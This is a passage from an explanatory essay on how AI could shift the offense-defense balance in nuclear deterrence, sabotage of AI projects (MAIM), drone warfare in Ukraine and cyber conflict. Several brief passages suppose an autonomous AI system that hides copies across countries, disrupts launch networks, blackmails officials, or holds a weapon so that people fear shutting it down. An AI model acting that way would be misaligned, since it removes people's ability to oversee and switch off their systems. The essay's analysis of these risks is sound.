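and on average three missiles survive. Even at 99.9 percent per missile, there is a one in four chance that at least one survives. In practice the chances aren't independent, because one flaw in the attacker's tracking could leave dozens of missiles untouched. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

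Like Van Evera, Jervis thought that nuclear weapons amounted to an advantage for defense. A second-strike force is fairly cheap, both sides can have one at the same time, and neither has to match every addition to the other's arsenal. This depends on the weapons being hard to destroy, unlike the bombers on exposed runways in his example of a first-strike advantage.

Deterrence can also protect a weak power from a far stronger one, which an ordinary defensive advantage often can't do. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet they have had little success forcing it to do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, two analysts of technology and national security, gave this example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy says disputes between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power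 than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run the greater risk. If that remains true, even a very large lead in AI might not let one state rule the others.

### Why a shield can be dangerous

A missile shield can make a first strike more attractive, even though it looks purely defensive. Suppose two states have 300 missiles each, and one builds a shield that can stop 15. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, since 285 missiles get through. But if its owner strikes first and destroys 95 percent of the other side's missiles, only 15 are left, and the shield can stop them all.

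The rival can see this too, so it may build more missiles, or plan to launch as soon as its radars show an attack, before anyone can check for a false alarm. Partly for these reasons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to keep their missile defenses very small. Defending silos is less of a problem than defending cities, because it protects a country's ability to retaliate without removing its rival's.

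AI could make shields cheaper. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an offense-defense balance of 1:10. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's stayed the same, the balance would be 10:1 in favor of the shield. But conquest would become easier, because the shield's owner could strike first and then intercept the rival's surviving missiles.

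Current missile defenses fall far short of this. Lalwani points out that a defender has less than half an hour to detect, track and hit possibly hundreds of missiles moving at twenty times the speed of sound. The United States could probably stop a single missile but not a barrage, and decoys are much cheaper than interceptors. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

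Even a perfect missile defense might not be enough. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon asks why a state that could no longer rely on missiles wouldn't smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, the way traffickers smuggle drugs.

### What deterrence needs

Nuclear deterrence has involved a few states, each with cities and a government to lose, and a missile's path shows where it came from. AI could give great destructive power to attackers who are more numerous, have no cities or government to lose, or are harder to trace.

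| | Attack by a state using AI | Attack by a small group | Attack by an autonomous AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the victim still retaliate?** | Probably, if it is a nuclear power with well-hidden weapons. | Yes. A small group can't disarm a large state. | Uncertain. The system might disrupt the networks that carry launch orders. |
| **Does it know who attacked?** | Usually after a missile attack, but often not after sabotage or a cyberattack. | Often not. | Perhaps not. The system may run in several countries and imitate other attackers. |
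| **Does the attacker have something to lose?** | Yes: cities, territory and its government. | Sometimes, but not if its members expect to die. | It depends on the system's goals and whether it has other copies. |
| **Are there few enough attackers?** | Yes, at present. | No. There could be thousands. | Perhaps not, since software is easy to copy. |

States fit the model of nuclear deterrence best, although their AI weapons may not. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask whom a victim should punish after an attack by an autonomous swarm with no clear operator. Firms fit the model less well because they have no nuclear forces and must rely on their home governments to retaliate.

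Small groups are the hardest case for deterrence. Suppose every actor with a catastrophic weapon has a one in a thousand chance of using it each year, regardless of threats of retaliation. With nine such actors, the chance that at least one attacks in a given year is just under 1 percent, but with a thousand it is 63 percent. Fearon thinks the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups is a more serious danger from advanced AI than conquest by a great power, and retaliation offers little protection against it.

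An autonomous AI system might be easier to deter than a suicidal terrorist. If it needed certain data centers to achieve its goals, people could threaten to destroy them. But a system with hidden copies could accept the loss of one site, and carrying out the threat might also shut down hospitals and banks that used the same computers. An AI system could also deter people. If it had copies in many countries and controlled a dangerous weapon, it would have its own second-strike force, and people might be afraid to turn it off.

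### Whether AI could find the hidden weapons

The argument that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy is older than today's AI. In 2017 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press pointed to improvements in missile accuracy. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows only with the cube root of the bomb's power, so an attacker that halves its average miss can use a bomb one eighth as powerful. Pimpale infers from their work that a future strike on nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would weaken one of the moral restraints on launching it.

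Accuracy doesn't help against a target the attacker can't find, and AI could matter more for finding targets. An hour after it was last seen, a missile truck that moves at 60 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometers. After five minutes, the area is only about 80 square kilometers, which a few warheads might cover. Intelligence agencies already collect more images and signals than their analysts can examine, and AI can go through them faster. The defender can respond by driving faster, since doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area to search. It can also hang netting over roads or build decoy trucks, neither of which requires advanced AI.

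Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker could use AI to combine sonar with measurements of magnetic disturbances and satellite images of faint wakes. But it would still have to find every submarine at once, while its rival jammed the sensors and played recordings of submarines underwater as decoys. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. The analyst Tom Stefanick, whom Winter-Levy cites in the 80,000 Hours interview, expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for at least twenty years.

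Pimpale thinks a country with a large lead in AI could overcome these difficulties by the mid-2030s, because AI might cut the cost of military hardware by 90%. The country could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. A rival without such AI would still pay the old prices for everything it built in response.

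Pimpale's evidence for the size of the saving comes from two space launch companies. Research, development and administration account for between 49 and 69 percent of their spending, so removing those costs would cut the total by a factor of about two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to eliminate between two thirds and four fifths of the cost of production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. Pimpale partly answers this by pointing out that some parts are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a $100,000 instrument for orienting satellites contains perhaps a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Even so, a tenfold saving looks optimistic without much better robots, and some of the rival's best responses, such as netting and decoys, are already cheap.

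Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI could help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective instead of making the battlefield transparent. The defender only needs to keep the attacker in doubt. Even a very capable AI system might be unable to determine whether it has found all of a rival's missiles or only the ones the rival let it find.

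Fearon reaches a similar conclusion from the limits on what any intelligence could do. No intelligence could predict a coin toss made in private, so a commander who chose routes at random would remain unpredictable until the orders went out. It also could not rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. His main exception is an AI system that could manipulate or blackmail the officers and leaders who control the weapons. He has no answer to that, though he doubts that nuclear war would be among our five worst problems if such a system existed.

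An attacker might try to prevent retaliation by disrupting communications instead. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command networks the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. Nuclear powers have prepared for losing communications. British submarines carry a sealed letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to launch automatically if the country's leaders were dead.

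The case that second-strike forces are safe today is strong, but it is weaker for a period of very rapid progress, when one state might improve its search methods faster than others could respond. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites but might not notice better software for analyzing existing images.

Experts and policymakers also disagree about how complete a first strike would have to be. Many academics think the prospect of losing even a few cities is enough to deter any government, so being able to destroy 90 percent of a rival's missiles achieves little. US policy has long aimed at limiting the damage from a nuclear war, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that takes this view could find AI useful for locating a rival's missiles even if some would be missed.

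Deterrence could also become more dangerous even if it continued to work. A state that fears for its weapons may build more of them, give junior officers the authority to launch, or prepare to launch at the first warning. Each step makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed but an accidental war more likely. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state could attack because it believed, even wrongly, that a rival was close to a disarming strike.

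### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to build an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state knows this, none should expect such an attempt to succeed.

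The sabotage would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centers and possibly wider hostilities. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the example of a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation of AI without human involvement, which they say should provoke sabotage. They argue that current projects are easy to damage because their data centers are so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, security at most laboratories is poor, and the supply chain for advanced chips depends on a few fragile links.

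Under MAIM, several powers would therefore continue to exist because attacking an AI project would be easier than defending it, so no state could take over. A state that made its data centers invulnerable would weaken the arrangement, much as a missile shield weakens nuclear deterrence. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against fortifying AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

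MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that the threat is mainly to sabotage the project before the dangerous system exists, so it doesn't rely on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption, though it is closer to preventive attack. They think it answers the problem of attribution, since fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody would know who was responsible.

### Would the threat work?

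Critics doubt that states would recognize a bid for dominance in time. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that chips and data centers are visible but better algorithms are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials with a strong model that had taken far less money and computing power than its American competitors. A state could miss such an advance and act too late, or mistake an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for dominance and start a needless war.

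AI also has no obvious equivalent of a missile launch. AI research is being automated gradually, and a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact limits. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They also expect AI systems to need months or years of autonomous research to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The comparison is weak, because a research program is harder to recognize than a blackout. States might agree to inspections, but a government that expected to win would have little reason to admit inspectors.

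A second doubt is whether sabotage could stop a project or only delay it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the most advanced AI development, notes that developers save their work and can return to an earlier version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also describes several simulation exercises, seen by its author, in which the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but did not stop them.

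Partial success may not deter anyone. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, its project costs 10, and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping it. The state expects to gain

0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10

so it goes ahead. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to make the project unattractive. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make a related objection. A state that gives up its project loses the project anyway, so the threat of losing it to sabotage is no reason to stop.

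Rivals could add another punishment, such as attacks on other industries. If that reduced the state's payoff by 20 whenever the sabotage succeeded, its expected gain would fall to −6, and the state would stop. But MIRI warns that such threats are much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

Delay could still be useful if the goal is only to keep several powers in existence. If sabotage repeatedly slowed the leader more than its rivals, no power might ever get far enough ahead to rule the others. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article adds that stealing the leader's model could also narrow the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every project, because guarding against sabotage leaves a state with less to spend on research.

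The third doubt concerns escalation. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat of sabotage would not deter the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an unrestricted race would tempt states to attack each other's projects anyway, and that a clear series of steps would make the attacks less chaotic. This is a fair reply to the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but a doctrine that made strikes on data centers seem legitimate could also make them more common.

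Threats to sabotage a rival's AI would be most believable when nuclear deterrence seemed about to fail. If Fearon is right that deterrence will survive, a state that falls behind in AI can still protect itself from conquest, and bombing its rival's data centers would be a reckless way to avoid a smaller loss. But if its submarines and missile trucks were about to become visible, the same state might think it had to act while it could still retaliate. A mistake would also be most dangerous at that point.

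In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite approach, discouraging attacks by making AI infrastructure more resilient, modeled on the stabilization of the Cold War. Whether this is safer than leaving the infrastructure exposed depends on how large a lead AI can give. If no lead is decisive, a well-protected data center is like a hardened missile silo, because it removes the temptation to strike first. But if a lead can be decisive, the protection is more like a missile shield, and rivals may want to attack before it is finished.

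## Autonomous weapons and the effect of larger forces

The offense-defense balance can depend on the number of weapons each side has as well as their type. This matters for AI because the supply of trained people has always limited the size of armed forces. If machines both build and steer weapons, two rivals could each field far larger forces than any army does now. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022. In 2025 they made 4.5 million first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies using video from an onboard camera.

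Garfinkel and Dafoe examine how the offense-defense balance changes when both sides invest more. In their models, increased investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

### A border with ten crossings

Suppose a border has ten places where an army could cross, all equally easy to defend. At most 10,000 soldiers can usefully fight at each one, because a denser force would get in its own way and be an easy target for artillery. Defenders fight from cover, so each can hold off two attackers.

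The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it does best to spread its soldiers evenly, while the attacker does best to pack as many soldiers as possible into a few crossings. Suppose each side has 10,000 soldiers and there are ten crossings. The defender puts 1,000 soldiers at each crossing, and the attacker sends its whole army to one. The 1,000 defenders there cancel out 2,000 attackers, and the other 8,000 get through.

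The table shows what happens as the forces grow. The last two columns drop the assumption of equal forces and show what the attacker would need to get 10,000 soldiers across.

| Defender's soldiers | Defenders at each crossing | Attackers who get through if forces are equal | Attackers needed to get 10,000 through | Offense-defense balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 1.4:1 |
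| 20,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 | 0.9:1 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 12,000 | 28,000 | 0.93:1 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 | 1.25:1 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | No number is enough | No upper limit |

The conflict shifts from defense-dominant to offense-dominant and back, although the soldiers and their weapons stay the same. At first the defender's line is so thin that a larger attacking army mostly produces a larger breakthrough. Later the defender has enough soldiers to fill the gaps, and the attacker can no longer find a crossing where it has the advantage it needs.

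In general, let N be the number of crossings, M the most soldiers who can usefully fight at one, B the local advantage an attacker needs, and D the size of the defending army. An attacker that fills k crossings to the limit gets

S = k × (M − B × D/N)

soldiers through, or none if the figure in brackets is negative. The border is therefore secure once D reaches N × M/B, which in the example is 50,000.

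Beyond that point the defender is safe from an attacker of any size, which an ordinary defensive advantage doesn't guarantee. A small power with a short border could hold out against one a hundred times richer. But the threshold depends on M, and machines might be able to fight closer together than people can. If 20,000 could fight at each crossing, the defender would need 100,000 soldiers instead of 50,000. The defender also has to keep growing until it reaches the threshold. If it stops at 20,000 while its rival reaches 100,000, the rival can attack all ten crossings at once and get 60,000 through.

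The idea that a front needs a certain density of troops goes back to the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart. Biddle and others built a more detailed model in 1991, with several dozen parameters, and found the same rise and fall. Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the pattern with the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies kept Germany guessing about where they would land, which forced it to spread its troops along the coast. Germany might have held every likely beach comfortably if both sides had had much larger armies, and the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything if both armies had been much smaller.

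### Why drones may differ from missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern, though it could also arise without them:

- an attack on a point nearly always fails if the defender has covered that point as fully as possible;
- the defender can eventually cover every point that fully;
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker can greatly outmatch the defender at one point or more;
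- the whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but achieves something worthwhile if it succeeds anywhere.

They find the same pattern in the search for software flaws, where the points are the flaws themselves.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its missile. If an enemy fires 10 missiles, two get through on average. If it fires 1,000 and the ship has 1,000 interceptors, 200 get through on average. A solid wall of interceptors around the ship could prevent this, but that many would interfere with and even destroy one another. Growth on both sides therefore continues to help the attacker.

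Drones that defend against other drones might do better. They can hover, coordinate their movements and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might close off the airspace around what it is defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain. It also assumes that drones will be the main defense against drones, but guns or other weapons might be instead.

### Movement and surprise in Ukraine

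Armies usually try to break through a front as the attacker does in the example, by gathering tanks, infantry and artillery at one point before the defender can respond. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, explains why this has become hard. Drones and other sensors spot troops while they are still assembling, and Ukrainian units often lay mines along the expected route before the attack begins. Accurate weapons can destroy mine-clearing vehicles before they get near the front. Soldiers who do break through soon run short of supplies because drones attack their supply trucks.

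Drone crews in neighboring sectors can also join the defense. This weakens the attacker's main advantage in the border example, which is that most of the defenders are in the wrong place. With 20,000 soldiers on each side, there are 2,000 defenders at each crossing and the attacker breaks through. If drone crews at each of the two nearest crossings could add the strength of another 2,000 defenders, the attacker would face the equivalent of 6,000 and fail.

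In February 2025 Ukraine set out to create a "kill zone" 10 to 15 kilometers deep along the front, according to the Polish research center OSW (2025). By that autumn Watling estimated that the belt in which Ukrainian drones systematically attack Russian forces was about 30 kilometers deep. Russian soldiers try to cross in groups of two to five, behind sheets that hide their body heat, while a commander watches by drone and directs them by radio. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn 2026) reports that drones cause 75 to 85 percent of casualties in the frontline kill zone.

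The front has also moved very little. Russia gained 1,874 square miles in 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine, and only 46 in the first ten months of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Ten Months of War to Gain 46 Square Miles* (2026) reports these figures from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank. ISW put Russia's net gain in November at about 8 square miles, as the Ukrainian outlet Факти ICTV reported in *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff claimed that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month, but this is one army's estimate of its enemy's losses and is hard to check.

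All this looks like the later stage of the model, in which defenders have filled the gaps, but the number of drones can't fully explain it. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Ukraine built about four million drones and other robotic systems in 2025 and would build five or six million in 2026. That is an increase of at most half, while Russia's average monthly gain fell by 97 percent. George Barros of ISW credits a new campaign of drone strikes on Russian supply routes well behind the front. Watling adds that Russia trains its infantry badly and fails to exploit the openings it creates. An army of the same size that fought better might have gained more.

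Attack is still possible. In September 2026 Ukraine began Operation Vivaldi, a counterattack near the town of Lyman. Its drones first cut Russian supply lines, then struck Russian drone pilots as infantry and armored vehicles advanced. The Ukrainian commander said his forces had retaken 107 square miles by mid-October. Barros told the Hindustan Times that this restored the movement of heavy vehicles, but that the corps responsible was one of Ukraine's best and had ample resources.

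### Cheap weapons and constant observation

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) found that drones used in recent wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh were vulnerable to jamming and air defenses, and needed expensive equipment and skilled people to support them. Many analysts had expected drones to favor attackers because they are cheap to replace and hard for radar to detect. The researchers concluded that drones are part of an old contest between hiding and finding, in which anything the enemy can detect is likely to be destroyed.

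A companion article, *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), examines how well drones can evade radar. Flying slowly helps a drone only because radars are usually set to ignore slow objects, and operators can change that setting. Flying low helps much less against a radar mounted on a tall mast or an aircraft. A drone's small size reduces the range at which radar can detect it only slightly.

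This is strong evidence about the drones that the article covers, which weigh more than 600 kilograms, but not about the small ones that Ukraine and Russia have since built by the million. Small drones have changed the war a great deal, but on the ground they have mostly made advancing harder, so Calcara and colleagues were closer to the truth than the people they criticized. Their point about jamming holds up less well, because some drones now trail a fiber-optic cable that no jammer can block, and others can find their own way to a target.

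Constant observation tends to help defenders because attackers have to move, and moving makes them visible. But it can also help attackers, because defenders have to move too, at least to bring up food and ammunition. In July 2025, ISW reported on Ukrainian soldiers' accounts from near Pokrovsk, where Russia was on the offensive. The soldiers said Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one highway, so troops had to carry supplies on foot.

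Both results fit Biddle's view that an attacker must disperse, hide and suppress the defender's fire. Russia's tiny infantry groups disperse and hide, but often have little support. Operation Vivaldi did much more to suppress the defense and took far more ground. If Biddle is right, drones have made a good attack harder to organize but not impossible, and AI that plans and coordinates attacks better could restore some of the attacker's lost advantage.

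Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone swarms, gives two reasons in *Swords and Shields* why autonomous weapons may favor defenders. A weapon that only has to guard a known place needs less mobility, so it should be cheaper. Its software also has an easier task, since defenders know the terrain and can prepare it to confuse the attacker's machines. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9 combat robot had trouble detecting enemies more than 1.25 miles away, and its weapons were useless while it was moving. Better AI should reduce this problem, so the second advantage may not last.

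People who think drones favor attackers often point to the cost-exchange ratio, the price of a weapon compared with the price of stopping it. Horowitz and colleagues report that the Hornet, an American drone that Ukraine uses, costs less than $10,000 to produce. A Patriot missile costs several million dollars, so a defender that fired one at each Hornet would spend hundreds of times as much as the attacker.

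Such comparisons show why expensive missiles are a poor answer to cheap drones, but they don't show which side has the advantage. Defenders also use guns, jammers and nets, and they can build cheap drones of their own. If an interceptor drone cost $5,000 and hit its target half the time, each interception would cost $10,000 on average, about the same as a Hornet. Attackers also pay for the drones that don't reach their targets. A study by RUSI, a British defense institute, found that about 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range drones reach their targets when they saturate or break through Russian air defenses, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At $10,000 a drone, that would be $100,000 for each one that arrives, and long-range models may cost more. A full count would also include radars and crews, and armies rarely publish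 what they spend on each interception.

It is also unclear how far the lessons of Ukraine apply elsewhere. Some Western officials and arms makers believe that armies with better weapons would have less trouble with drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) disagrees, citing the trouble Iran's drones recently caused American and Gulf forces. Fried (2025), in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, doubts that aerial drones will dominate for long, given how quickly countermeasures are improving.

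### Taking territory and destroying things

In Ukraine, drones have made it harder to take territory but easier to destroy distant targets. In June 2026 Ukrainian drones badly damaged a refinery that supplies up to 40 percent of Moscow's fuel. GIS Reports expected it to stay closed for at least six months (*Eyewitness to war*, 2026). Russia's navy had already left its main base in Crimea to escape Ukrainian drone boats, but according to Horowitz and colleagues, Ukraine then hit its ships at Novorossiysk, hundreds of nautical miles from Ukrainian territory. Russia also stepped up its long-range attacks during 2026, even as its ground offensive stalled. ISW believes these attacks were meant to make civilian life unbearable and force Ukraine to surrender, as UA.News reported in *The Ukrainian Armed Forces advanced in the Sumy and Donetsk regions* (2026).

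Garfinkel and Dafoe's model may explain why the same weapons can favor the defender in one case and the attacker in another. An army that wants territory must cross the front, a limited space that defenders can fill with drones. But an attacker that only wants to destroy things can choose among thousands of refineries, depots and power stations. The RUSI study found that Russia has too many scattered sites to protect them all and that Ukraine has become better at finding the unprotected ones. In the model's terms, the number of sites (N) is so large that the defender is still at the stage where larger forces help the attacker.

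The two kinds of attack are connected, since destroying trucks and depots can decide who holds a village, but someone still has to occupy it. The military writer Amos Fox argues that drones have been strategically irrelevant in long land wars because they can't take or hold ground or protect a population, according to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*. "Irrelevant" is too strong, given what drones have done to stop Russia's advance, but he is right that flying machines are poorly suited to occupying territory. Machines on the ground may do better. Ukraine's defense minister said that ground drones carried out more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, mostly carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, as The Star reported in *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). In April President Zelensky described an assault by ground drones without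 any infantry, according to Grey Dynamics' *Ukraine*, but one assault doesn't show that machines could govern a captured city.

If this pattern lasts, many states could survive because none can occupy another. But they might be much poorer, because their factories and power stations would always be in danger and each state would have to spend heavily to protect them. Long-range strikes have not made either Russia or Ukraine surrender, and both have large populations that can repair damage and keep fighting.

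An AI company or AI system that depended on a few large data centers would be less resilient than a state, and a rival could eliminate it without occupying any territory. A defensive advantage on the ground would then protect states but not the AI powers inside them. These powers could spread their computers over many small sites, but this might make them less efficient, and every site would need its own protection.

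### Full autonomy and striking first

People still make many of the important decisions in drone attacks. For example, a person chooses the target for Ukraine's TFL-1, which can then finish the attack by itself if jamming cuts its data link. These links are a serious weakness. In November 2026, disruptions to Starshield, a military satellite network, increased Ukraine's drone losses, led Ukraine to cancel some strikes and made Russian drones harder to intercept, according to an ISW assessment in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ані російські, ані українські сили не просунулися на фронті 28 листопада* (2026).

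Fully autonomous drones would not need control links to pilots, and the number of pilots would no longer limit how many drones could attack together. Suppose a state has 100,000 drones but only 2,000 pilots. A defender that can stop 3,000 drones an hour might survive fifty separate waves of 2,000, but not all 100,000 in a single hour. The state would gain much more from a surprise attack if the drones could fly themselves.

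Surprise is most valuable when the other side keeps important weapons in a few known places. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and destroyed bombers parked at air bases. These aircraft were vulnerable in much the same way as the bombers on exposed runways in Jervis's example of a first-strike advantage.

Faster decisions could add to the danger. If a swarm can reach its targets in ten minutes, a government that takes fifteen to check a warning will respond too late, so it may let its machines retaliate automatically. This carries the same risk of acting on a false alarm as launching nuclear missiles on warning. The risk is greater if both sides do this, because each system would react to the other's response.

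Autonomous weapons put fewer of a state's own people at risk, as Kallenborn notes in *Swords and Shields*, and this may also make leaders more willing to fight. In Fearon's model, peace is less stable when states lose less by fighting.

Large numbers of cheap weapons could, however, reduce the value of a first strike, because they are easy to scatter. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's drone industry, but Horowitz and colleagues write that the attacks have not seriously reduced Ukraine's ability to build or launch drones, because the work is spread over many small workshops. Like a second-strike force, a scattered drone force is hard to destroy in one blow. The main exception is a flaw in the drones' shared software, which could let an enemy disable thousands of them at once, even if they were widely scattered.

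## Cyber attack and defense

A flaw in a program is present in every copy of it, so someone who finds the flaw can use it to attack computers on another continent. Many officials and scholars believe this gives attackers the advantage, though they have argued about it for decades. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments for each side and considers how AI would change them. He doubts that there is a single answer, because attackers' goals range from stealing a design to shutting down a power grid.

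### What favors each side

| Favors the defender | Favors the attacker |
|---|---|
| An attacker must get past every layer of the defense. | One success is enough for many goals. |
| Attacks take time to prepare. | Attackers choose when to strike. |
| Defenders outnumber attackers and share what they learn. | Attackers choose whom to strike. |
| Defenders decide how their networks are built. | Defenders must keep their systems running, which limits what they can change. |
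| Defenders can watch their own networks. | Targets are easy to find, while attackers hide. |
| Backups and manual controls let defenders recover. | Attackers choose what to steal or damage. |
| Defenders can run powerful computers on site. | Defenders need approval for purchases and countermeasures. |
| An attack may provoke retaliation. | Developers repeat the same mistakes in many programs. |
| Most attacks are illegal. | Many systems depend on the same component or supplier. |

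If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, defenders must cut each attempt's chance of success to a tenth to keep the number of break-ins constant. More attempts also give defenders more opportunities to notice and trace the attackers.

Lohn thinks expert-level AI could help weak defenders a great deal. Large companies already have specialists who watch their networks around the clock. A small hospital can't afford them, but it could run AI systems that do the same work. It might even become a harder target than a large company because it has fewer computers to protect. Defenders can also run the best AI their budget allows, while an attacker who has broken in must use a small AI system or send data out to a larger one, and either could reveal the attack.

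AI could shorten the time needed to prepare a cyberattack. One explanation for the limited effect of Russia's cyberattacks in 2022 is that its hackers had too little time to prepare before the invasion of Ukraine. If preparation took days instead of months, a cyberattack could support a surprise invasion or missile strike. This would increase the advantage of striking first, which makes peace harder to keep in Fearon's model.

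Defenders may also weaken their own ability to recover. A power station's staff can keep it going after a cyberattack if they know how to run it by hand. Once AI systems run the station, its owners may remove the manual controls, or the staff may forget how to use them.

### Who finds the flaws

Suppose a system has N = 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender both search for them, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The defender immediately repairs everything it finds. The attacker can then use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. On average, their number is

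N × p × (1 − p)

and the chance that there is at least one is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^N

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws known only to the attacker, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 25 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 9 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

Better searching on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern for growing armies. But the average number of flaws understates the risk if the attacker needs only one. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the average falls from 25 to one, but the attacker still gets in 63 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 1 percent requires a p of 0.9999.

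Several layers of defense help a great deal. If the attacker needs a flaw in each of three separate systems like this one, its chance of success is 0.63³, or 25 percent, at p = 0.99, and less than 0.1 percent at p = 0.999. However, an attacker that doesn't care whom it hits can try many targets. Even at p = 0.999, an attacker that tried 1,000 such three-layered targets, all with independent flaws, would have a better than even chance of getting into at least one.

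The results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Lohn imagines a defender that prepares for a million methods of attack and a weaker attacker that thinks of only a thousand. The attacker gets in if the defender has missed any of those thousand. This is quite likely if both sides think of methods at random, but impossible if the defender thinks of everything the attacker does.

### The delay before a repair

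Real defenders take time to repair flaws. Suppose a company learns of 100 flaws a year and takes 30 days to install each repair. On average, it will have about eight known flaws unrepaired at any moment. If each repair takes one day, the average falls to about 0.3, and if it takes four hours, to about 0.05. A company that finds nearly every flaw could therefore still be easy to attack if it is slow to install repairs.

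A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about two months earlier. Many victims had not installed the update.

Defenders often have good reasons to be slow. A hospital can't restart its systems whenever it likes, and a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers and grounded flights. AI could help by testing updates before anyone installs them. Lohn thinks greater speed may help defenders more than attackers, because attackers already move quickly and defenders have more room to improve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organizations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's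 Offensive Capabilities*.

### AI attacks on test networks in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated company networks and measures how far AI models get when attacking them without human help. Its results changed quickly during 2026.

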